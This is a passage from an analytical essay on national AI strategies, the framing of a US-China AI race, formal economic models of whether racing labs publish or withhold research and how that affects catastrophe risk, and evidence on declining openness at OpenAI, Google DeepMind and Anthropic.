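| November 2018 | Germany | About €3 billion | By 2025 | Prosperity, competitiveness and European values |
| February 2019 | United States | None | – | Keeping American leadership |

Canada and Japan acted four months before China released its plan, so they can't have been responding to it. In Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the finance minister talked mostly about middle-class jobs. An OECD database entry for the *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* gives a more direct explanation, that Canadian talent was in demand around the world and the work had to stay in Canada for the country to benefit. Canada was competing with any employer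 that might hire its scientists, many of them companies.

Japan's first AI strategy came from a council that three ministries had set up on the prime minister's instructions, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Holding Second Joint Symposium on Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2017). Two years later, in the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), the government admitted that Japan had fallen behind during a "fierce battle for supremacy" among companies, notably American and Chinese ones. The race it described was commercial, and the government joined because Japan's own companies were losing.

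The Emirati government had mostly domestic aims. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) presents AI as the next step after online public services and suggests it could halve some government costs. The country's aim to lead the world appears only in a later document, the UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*.

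France wrote the most openly about rivals. Its strategy drew largely on *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018), a report by a mathematician and member of parliament whose team had visited Palo Alto and Beijing. Villani wrote that American and Chinese investment far exceeded Europe's and that France and Europe were in many ways already "cybercolonies". But his examples of dependence involved American companies: Microsoft's agreement with the education ministry and the security service's use of Palantir's software. The report's economic chapter, *An Economic Policy Based on Data* (AI for Humanity), describes China's 2030 plan as a response to the United States and asks whether such a duopoly leaves any room for France or Europe. France's €1.5 billion was all government money, according to *The Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence*.

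Only about a third of Britain's "£1 billion deal" was new public money. According to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, the package contained £603 million of newly allocated money from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million from existing budgets. At the launch, the UK government (2018) put new public funding at just over £300 million and new private investment at just under £300 million. Ministers warned that if Britain waited, "other countries will seize the advantage", but did not name those countries.

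In *AI*, the German government announced around €3 billion in funding by 2025 and hoped that companies would match it. Kung found that only €500 million of this was in the 2019 federal budget. The government later raised the commitment to €5 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Germany updates its AI strategy*. Reuters' *Germany plans 3 billion in AI investment* (2018) describes the original plan as an attempt to catch up with America and Asia, because digital technology threatened the manufacturing industries that Germany's exports depend on.

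None of these six governments named AlphaGo when it gave its reasons. Only France and Japan named China, and Japan did not do so until 2019. Villani came closest to naming AlphaGo, listing Go among the games at which machines had beaten people. The British government named DeepMind, but as one of the companies that made the country strong in AI. Because a London company had built AlphaGo, it was very unlikely to be a Sputnik moment for Britain.

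Counting mentions of China probably understates its influence. The German announcement doesn't mention China, but DW reported that Chancellor Angela Merkel had spoken in April 2018 of the need to compete with China on AI. AlphaGo may also have influenced officials who didn't mention it. But South Korea's president had openly credited the match, and no one in these six governments had an obvious reason to hide a similar motive.

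Kung's survey also lists the European Union's plan of December 2018, with at least €1 billion a year for research and €4.9 billion for other measures. It lists a further €380 million in the Netherlands and €266 million in Finland. The Brussels think tank CEPS wrote at the time that political leaders were rushing for an advantage in AI and that Europe was struggling to keep pace with the United States and China. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but the strategy Russia published in October 2019 included no funding figure.

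### The American response

American commentators reacted to China's plan within days, but the federal government took much longer. In July 2017 Axios described the country as "mostly wringing its hands" while the Trump administration tried to cut government spending on science. According to *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022), members of the administration thought AI needed no moonshot and would do best if the government stayed out of the way.

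The defence secretary, Jim Mattis, disagreed. In the spring of 2018 he sent President Trump a memo asking for a national strategy and arguing that the country was not keeping pace with the plans of China and others. Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Initiative in February 2019. Hine and Floridi say it is difficult to prove that the memo caused the order, but the order reflected themes from the Pentagon's own AI strategy. The initiative was slow and cheap compared with the response to Sputnik, when Congress created NASA within ten months of the Soviet launch and gave it a budget.

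The most forceful official warning came from the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its 2021 report said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's yearly request to Congress for AI funding slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer. Other writers used a figure of $4 billion for 2020, which must come from a broader definition of AI.

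Hine and Floridi also counted how often each side's policy documents name the other. "China" appears 205 times in the commission's full report and three times in an Obama administration report on AI and the economy, where the subject was Chinese students' skill at maths. The commission's report is far longer, so per word it names China about six times as often. Only one of the Chinese national documents they studied mentions America, mostly in connection with technical standards. This suggests that the American government wrote about China much more than the Chinese government did about America. But a search for names misses passages such as the 2030 plan's warning about "international competition", which doesn't name any country.

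### DeepSeek and a second Sputnik moment

In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, a Sputnik moment. According to Alice Han's essay in Engelsberg Ideas, *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, R1 beat o1, a leading OpenAI model, on several maths and programming tests and was 27 times cheaper to use. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent in a day. Many investors clearly thought China had caught up or might be about to.

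It is harder to find a government decision that R1 caused. DeepSeek released the model on 20 January, the day Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The White House AI adviser David Sacks later cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke it. Within the week Trump also announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Companies can't arrange a project of that size in a few days, so they must have been planning it before R1 came out. A congressional advisory commission had already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI in November 2024. As in South Korea in 2016, politicians could use a sudden event to justify plans that already existed.

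Some writers questioned whether R1 should have come as a shock. Han noted that it seemed weaker than American models in private tests on real-world tasks. A writer who had worked at Baidu argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* that China had spent years building the research, computing and engineering workforce it needed, starting well before anyone outside had heard of DeepSeek. Han thinks historians may instead choose AlphaGo as the true Sputnik moment, because it alerted China to America's lead. That fairly describes how some Chinese experts reacted, but the 2030 plan had too many other causes for AlphaGo to explain it alone.

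The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Transformer lists measures to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws and increase government purchases of AI. These policies mainly help companies spend their own money.

The distinction between public and private money also matters for the largest sums of 2025 and 2026. Stargate's $500 billion is a corporate project that a president announced. China's $138 billion venture fund mixes local government and private money over 20 years. South Korea's 9.4 trillion won for 2027 is public money that parliament has approved. In March 2026 Japan set a sales target of 20 trillion yen for AI robots by 2040, similar to the output targets in China's 2030 plan, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion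 AI robot market by 2040* (2026). Canada is still trying to attract researchers. The strategy it adopted in June 2026 expands CIFAR's programme of research chairs and will recruit some chairs from abroad, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*.

### Is it really a race?

Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues. They argue that American companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation, and that the idea misrepresents what China is doing. Their opponents include the security commission, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. These opponents think the country with the best AI will gain a military and economic advantage, whatever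 China's government says it wants.

The critics' most striking evidence is a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, warned people from American intelligence agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most mental tasks. Altman said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public funding to compete with the Chinese project. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

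Nothing in the public record of Chinese spending supports Altman's claim. Even the AI megaproject's first call for proposals was worth only about $131 million. A secret programme could exist without appearing in any budget, but Altman was asking for billions, and his claim needed better evidence than that possibility.

Other companies have made similar appeals. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The best estimates for 2018 showed no such gap, though Wang spoke some years later. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a California AI safety bill warned that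 it would let China take the lead.

This evidence shows who benefits from talk of a race, but those who benefit can still be right. The companies also want different policies. Anthropic has used the rivalry to argue for stricter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling more widely. Transformer's funding doesn't suggest an obvious bias. Its main funder, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also supported CSET and RAND, two research organisations that the article says helped shape the Biden administration's strategy of containing China.

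The critics' case that China's government isn't racing to build AGI rests on evidence about policy and funding, not on anyone's motives. China's 2025 AI Plus initiative focuses on getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, and doesn't mention AGI. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that Chinese leaders see the technology in "a very instrumental way", as a means to economic, political and social goals a few years off. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably require. Zhipu, a Chinese lab that does aim for AGI, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

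In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese developers are racing, but with different priorities from American ones: efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Chan attributes these priorities partly to constraints on the industry and partly to government policy.

Those constraints make spending weaker evidence of intentions. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would have to economise even if they and the government wanted AGI as badly as anyone in California does. Official documents are also more competitive than the critics' summary suggests. The 2030 plan aimed for a "first-mover advantage", and the 2026 Five-Year Plan mentions general AI and calls for faster military use of civilian technology. Transformer considers the wording on general AI cautious,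 and it is, but a government could start a crash programme without announcing it.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* relies on that last possibility. It predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually wake up to AGI, and argued that the free world's survival was at stake. If so, evidence that Beijing cares mainly about factories today doesn't settle much. Amodei warned that China could overtake the United States "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Another 2024 essay, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed that a group of democracies should build a lead, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated. Both writers had something to gain, since Amodei runs a company that competes to build such systems, and Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data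 centres soon after *Situational Awareness* was published.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. If American officials act as though China is rushing towards AGI, Chinese officials may decide to start. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai gave a small example of the damage already done, saying that the Action Plan's opening line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. The security side can reply that holding back is also risky, since a rival might go ahead anyway and nobody could be sure of finding out in time.

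Much depends on whether the first country to build the most capable AI could keep its advantage. In a panel discussion recorded in Columbia SIPA's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2026), one speaker saw enormous advantages in leading at the frontier but doubted that they would carry over to the wider economy, where later and weaker models might be good enough. If that is right, the commission's worry makes more sense for weapons, intelligence and hacking, where a short lead could matter a great deal, than for industry, where China's emphasis on wide use may be the better strategy.

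The Trump administration has moved partway towards this view. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. A government can pursue that goal by selling as much as possible abroad, whether or not its labs reach AGI first.

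## In theory, should a race make labs publish less?

A race gives labs reasons both to publish less and to publish more, and theory alone can't determine which are stronger. A lab that profits from being ahead has good reason to keep its methods secret, and a national race can make that lead more valuable. But publishing helps a lab hire, win over outside developers and undercut whoever is in the lead. Most formal models of AI races instead examine whether openness makes a race safer. Their conclusions seem to conflict largely because the models cover different kinds of disclosure.

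### One lab's choice

Suppose a lab has found a better way to train its models and is deciding whether to publish it. The benefit of publishing, B, comes from attracting recruits, building the lab's reputation, and having outsiders adopt and improve the method. The expected loss is the product of the chance that rivals lack the idea (p), the months of lead the lab would keep by staying silent (L), and the value of a month's lead (v). The net value of publishing now, compared with never publishing, is therefore B − p × L × v.

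In an invented example, B is $20 million, p is 0.5 and L is 6 months. If a month's lead is worth $5 million, the expected cost of publishing is 0.5 × 6 × 5 = $15 million, which leaves a net gain of $5 million. The lab could instead impose a publication embargo, a fixed delay between finishing the research and publishing it. After a six-month embargo it would have no lead left to lose, but the benefit would have shrunk to $4 million, because the paper would be old news and someone else might have published something similar. The lab therefore gains more by publishing at once. If a month's lead is worth $10 million, the expected cost rises to $30 million and publishing at once loses $10 million, so the lab does better with the embargo, which still gains $4 million.

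The lab switches to the embargo when v passes about 5.3, where 20 − 3v equals 4. A small rise in v from just below that point would change its policy, but at v = 10 the lab is already withholding, so doubling v again would have no visible effect. This makes the effect of a national race hard to detect, since commercial rivalry may have pushed a lab past the switching point before any government became involved.

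Close competition can also reduce what a lab loses by publishing, because the lab has little lead to give away. If several rivals are working on the same problem, p might be only 0.25 and L only 3. Even at v = 10, the expected loss is then 7.5, and publishing yields a net gain of 12.5.

The numbers also depend on what the lab discloses. Rivals gain less from a safety test than from a training method, and if the lab releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it the same day.

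### What a national race changes

Much of v comes from the commercial race. A national race can change the calculation by raising v, rewarding release, or leading the state to order secrecy or openness.

The main reason for a higher v is the prospect of national dominance through AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that this prospect could set off an intense race. But national advantage affects a lab's calculation only if the government pays for it, for example through contracts, or if the lab's managers care about it themselves. In the example, adding 1 to a commercial v of 5 would make the embargo the better choice, since publishing would then net 2. The paper also cites analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If they are right, L is small, and a lab protects less by not publishing than it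 thinks.

A government might also reward release, either because it wants developers around the world to build on its country's models or because it wants its own companies to share what they know. This reward adds to B, and at v = 10 the reward would have to exceed 14 for publishing at once to be better than the embargo. China's encouragement of open-source work under AI Plus is at least a small reward of this kind.

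A state can also override the calculation by giving labs orders. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that AI scientists strongly prefer to share their work, but that states may want more secrecy as the rewards become clearer. A government could also order labs to publish their safety tests. Rewards and orders can favour openness as well as secrecy, so even a fierce national race need not make labs publish less.

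### Why competitors publish

Economists have long argued that companies need some exclusivity to recover the cost of research, because anyone can copy an idea once it is public. Companies in research races still publish, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom collects several explanations from the economic literature in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

One is recruitment. Researchers want to publish because papers show other employers what they can do, and the most talented young researchers have the most to gain. A lab that bans publication must offer them something else, such as more money. If a race makes good researchers scarcer, B rises along with v.

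AI research after 2012 fits this explanation. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, using conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened without the breakthrough in deep learning. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than that estimate, a big increase for firms that averaged 23 a year per conference. At the same time, they were competing for a small pool of specialists, some of whom earned millions of dollars a year. The study shows that commercial rivals can publish more while competing hard, but not that competition for staff caused the extra papers. The firms also had far more computing power than most universities, which Ahmed and Wahed consider an important reason for the firms' growing share of research.

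Copying also takes time. If the rival in the invented example needed four months to reproduce the method, publishing would give away two months of lead instead of six. At v = 10, the expected loss would fall from 30 to 10, and publishing would bring a net gain of 10.

A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when others use its idea. Bostrom gives the example of a software firm that gives away its program and sells technical support. In AI, a company that rents out computing power could gain from a free model that increases demand for computing power.

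A company that is behind can use the same strategy to hurt the leader. If the leader charges for its model and a trailing company releases one nearly as good for free, the leader may have to cut its price. The trailing company reveals little to the leader, which probably knows its methods already. But the release also helps other companies that are behind, so the strategy makes sense only if the trailing company is more concerned about the leader than about them.

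Publishing can also help a lab set standards. Once outside developers have built their tools around one lab's code, rivals have to make their products compatible or persuade the developers to switch. Bostrom notes that by 2017 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had released software for building AI systems.

Patents can encourage labs either to publish or to keep their work secret. A patent office grants a patent only for something new, so a lab that expects to lose a patent race can publish its partial results, forcing the leader to make more progress before the leader has anything to patent. A lab that expects to win, however, has reason to hide its work until it files.

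Most of these reasons are stronger for companies that are behind, while the leader has the most to lose by publishing. A race could therefore make the leader publish less and its competitors publish more, so total published research could rise or fall.

### Models of disclosing capabilities

A lab may have good reasons to publish or withhold its research, but its choice may still be bad for everyone else. Most of the formal models deal with this problem, and in several of them labs disclose how capable they are but not the methods they used.

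In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

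A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a team minds losing as much as a disaster. Skill matters more as µ, which sets how much the teams can differ in skill, increases. When µ is low, the winner is usually whoever takes more risks.

These are the probabilities of disaster that their formulas give for two teams:

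| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 1.5 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 25% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 52% | 67% |

When both teams know each other's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between them. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the weaker team must accept a safety level of s minus the gap. Winning is then worth s minus the gap to the weaker team, while losing is worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The two are equal when s is the gap divided by e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the weaker team to overtake. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70 percent. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

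Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information tends to increase the danger and that "we'd be better off not knowing." This only weakly supports secrecy between labs. In the first column, nearly all of the increase in danger comes from teams learning their own capability, which no publication policy could prevent. Also learning the rival's capability adds only two percentage points. In the second column, where enmity and µ are lower, also learning the rival's capability makes disaster less likely.

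The model's results also depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a probability of winning that depends on the gap in performance and on how decisive small gaps are. In their formula, a state ahead by 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99 percent of the time when it is 10. They found that a race is less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, unless decisiveness is high. States that learn they are far apart are under less pressure, while those that learn they are close cut back on safety, and the second effect is larger only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

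They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the example of Albert Einstein, who urged the American government to work on an atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one. He later said that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

In both of these models, each side chooses only once and can't respond if its rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster. The firms can keep to a safe pace if each expects the other to start racing when it sees a breach. This works less well when new AI models stay hidden inside the firms for a while. For example, if safety research moves at half a firm's top speed, a firm that races unseen for six months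 gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

Fudenberg and Koh found that this delay matters most at intermediate levels of risk, where firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. If the risk is low enough, firms race however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, they can hold back even when the delay is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models, which could reveal a firm's progress without publishing its methods.

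### Models of disclosing methods

Rivals can use a published method to catch up, and Bostrom argued that this could make the last stage of a race more dangerous. If every lab has the same algorithms and code, the labs differ mainly in data and computing power, and more of them end up near the front. A leader may then be unable to pause without losing its place. If it needs six months to make a finished system safe, it can take that time with a two-year lead, but with a one-month lead it would have to let a less careful lab go first.

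*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, supports part of this argument. In its model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the weaker state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Publishing a method that lets it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology.

Bostrom still saw a case for some kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else, and openness about a lab's goals could build trust. Outsiders might spot dangers that a lab's own staff had missed. If labs expected to share the benefits whoever won, they would have less reason to rush. Even publishing methods might do little harm while the most dangerous systems were still far off, since rivals would learn those methods in time anyway. But a lab that plans to stop publishing later can't credibly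 promise to share what it eventually builds.

Bostrom's paper has no equations or estimates, so it can't show how much a given release would shorten a lead. It also leaves open whether a general rule of openness would speed up research, because companies might invest less in ideas they couldn't keep to themselves.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), openness makes the race safer because of that fall in investment. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Moving faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, which a lab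 is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

A racing lab goes too fast because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, with the other two labs bearing the rest, and because it hopes to take the prize from them. A rule that sets one speed for all three labs removes both incentives, since the danger then counts in full and no lab gets ahead.

| Gan's three labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
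|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan then supposed that every lab published its capability findings immediately. The three labs would share a single frontier, so none could arrive before the others. A lab that did more research would bring forward everyone's arrival and add to a danger they all shared, so it would weigh the same drawbacks and benefits that the common rule is based on. The labs would slow to the coordinated pace without anyone ordering them to. In the invented example, L would be zero because no lab could have a lead.

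The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule would cut it to 3.8 percent. The direction of the result is more informative than the 69 months, but even the direction holds only if extra time makes AI safer. If safety research achieved nothing during the delay, slowing down would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer.

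Immediate publication is a demanding condition. By Gan's formula, a lab with a one-year lead over two equally advanced rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. A six-month lead would give it about a 44 percent chance, so an ordinary publication embargo would restore much of the competition. Gan acknowledges this problem, and also notes that labs might keep some research private and that foreign rivals could read whatever the others published.

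Gan's model also assumes that all the labs publish, rather than letting them choose, and then works out how fast they go. If two labs published everything, the third could use their findings, keep its own and get ahead. Each lab would be tempted to do this, so the result supports a binding rule but doesn't predict that labs in a race will choose to be open.

### Why the models disagree

Gan and Bostrom agree that publishing methods shrinks the leader's advantage. In Gan's model this makes the race safer, because three labs with nothing to win from one another stop caring about speed. Bostrom expected it to make the race more dangerous, because a larger group of labs would probably include one willing to proceed without adequate safeguards. Gan's result holds only if every lab capable of racing also publishes, while Bostrom's worry arises when some lab can use what the others publish without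 slowing down itself.

A race between countries looks more like the situation Bostrom feared. If American labs published everything and slowed down, a Chinese lab could build on their work in private, and a Chinese lab that published would run the same risk from American labs. Gan's result might still hold if both countries took part and could detect cheating, but the model includes only domestic labs.

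Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Fudenberg and Koh about the effects of knowing how far rivals have got. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so they can use this knowledge only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to catch a rival that breaks an agreement. Their assumption seems closer to real AI development, where labs release new models every few months and can change their plans in between. But neither model includes published methods, so neither can support an argument that labs should release their code.

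### Sharing with some and not others

A lab can also share research with only a few outsiders. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the weaker competitor agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. Rivalry leads to more sharing in such a bargain, although the public might never see what was shared.

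Labs could make similar arrangements among themselves. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that they exchange safety methods and accident reports, but warns that fear of antitrust law may stop them. Competition law exists partly to prevent rivals from coordinating, and an agreement to pause development could look like an agreement to restrict output.

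A lab may also delay a release for reasons unrelated to its competitors. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab whose system could help both hackers and the people defending against them. If the lab releases it to everyone at once, the two sides improve together and the defenders gain nothing, but if the defenders get it first, they can use the head start to protect themselves. A lab with no rivals would have the same reason to wait, so a delay alone is not evidence of a race.

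None of these racing models treats companies and governments as separate players. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states build the technology themselves, while in Gan's, the labs answer to no government. Neither model includes a government that pays a lab to publish or forbids it from publishing.

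## Have leading labs become less open, and is competition the reason?

The leading American and British labs now publish much less about how they build their best models than they did in 2016. Most of that change came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and competition between companies explains it better than rivalry between countries. But the labs still publish many of their safety tests and have recently released some figures they used to keep private.

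### What DeepMind published about AlphaGo

DeepMind described AlphaGo's design in *Nature* in January 2016, six weeks before the match in Seoul. In October 2017, three months after China released the 2030 plan, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in a second *Nature* paper. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind never released the code or weights of either program.

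The papers were enough for others to build their own versions. Tencent's program Fine Art won a computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2017, before the second paper came out. Soon after that paper, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, which volunteers trained on their home computers. In 2018 Facebook released the code and weights of ELF OpenGo, which it had trained on 2,000 graphics processors and which won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Another Tencent team released the weights of its program PhoenixGo the same year.

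However, AlphaGo makes labs' earlier commitment to openness look stronger than it was, because DeepMind did not sell a Go program and lost little when Tencent and Facebook caught up. A month's lead in language models can now be worth a great deal, which gives labs more reason to withhold research. Some of the later secrecy may therefore come from a change in what labs work on rather than in their attitude to publishing.

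Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) noted in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few labs always published systems that others could run. Many left out the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical and commercial reasons.

### From the "less open" email to the embargo

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, predicted the change in an email on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI announced its founding. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open." Elon Musk, another founder, replied "Yup." In the fuller text of the email in VentureBeat, Sutskever also wrote that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

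Sutskever's reason was safety. He described a scenario in which AI suddenly starts to improve very fast and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. He argued that if OpenAI had published everything, "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware could build the unsafe one. The thread, which Internal Tech Emails has posted, also includes a message in which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind recommended a blog post on whether AI should be open and asked to hear the counter-arguments. DeepMind published AlphaGo's design less than four weeks later.

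Sutskever named no rival, but Sam Altman had already named Google. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. So OpenAI's founders were thinking about another American company from the start.

OpenAI published Sutskever's email in March 2024 in response to a lawsuit from Musk (UPI, 2024). The company had an obvious interest in choosing messages that showed Musk agreeing to secrecy. The email's date still matters, because Sutskever wrote it about eighteen months before China's plan and long before OpenAI had anything to sell.

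The first well-known case of an AI lab withholding a model was GPT-2, a program OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced that the company would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Researchers disagreed about the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who suggested that it was either futile or a way to create hype.

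OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. The start-up Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute also held back their large models that spring, which suggests the worry was sincere and fairly common. In November 2019 OpenAI released the largest version, with code and weights. By then, as OpenAI acknowledged, other groups had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 would no longer have prevented much.

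In 2020, OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 that included the model's size, but it withheld the weights and sold access to the model. It said the income would help pay for research and that controlling access would make misuse easier to stop. The income gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withhold the weights more than two years before ChatGPT.

The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 withheld much more. It contained test results and a long discussion of risks, but nothing about the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that month that safety was not yet as salient as competition. In his 2016 email, he had given safety as the reason for secrecy and competition for staff as a reason to publish.

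In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month publication embargo for some strategically important papers on generative AI. According to the summary of that report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the lab wanted to stop competitors from benefiting, and staff found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products or revealed valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

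| Date | Lab and case | What it withheld | Reason it gave | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Full model, for nine months | Misuse | None |
| June 2020 | OpenAI, GPT-3 | Weights | Misuse, and income for research | None |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Size, design, hardware, data and method | Competition and safety | None |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind, papers | Some generative AI research, for six months | Competition, as reported | None |
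| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | General access to the model | Hacking ability | None |

### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at American universities, is an attempt to measure disclosure directly. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it reveals the computing power used in the final training run. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the method and scored ten companies from public information. Their average score was 37 out of 100.

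For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 companies wrote reports on their own practices, often revealing new information, and the average rose to 58. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found an average of just under 41. Four of the leading labs appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
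|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |

The order of the four companies reversed completely in two years. (One passage of the 2025 edition gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the year-on-year changes it lists fit the scores in the table.)

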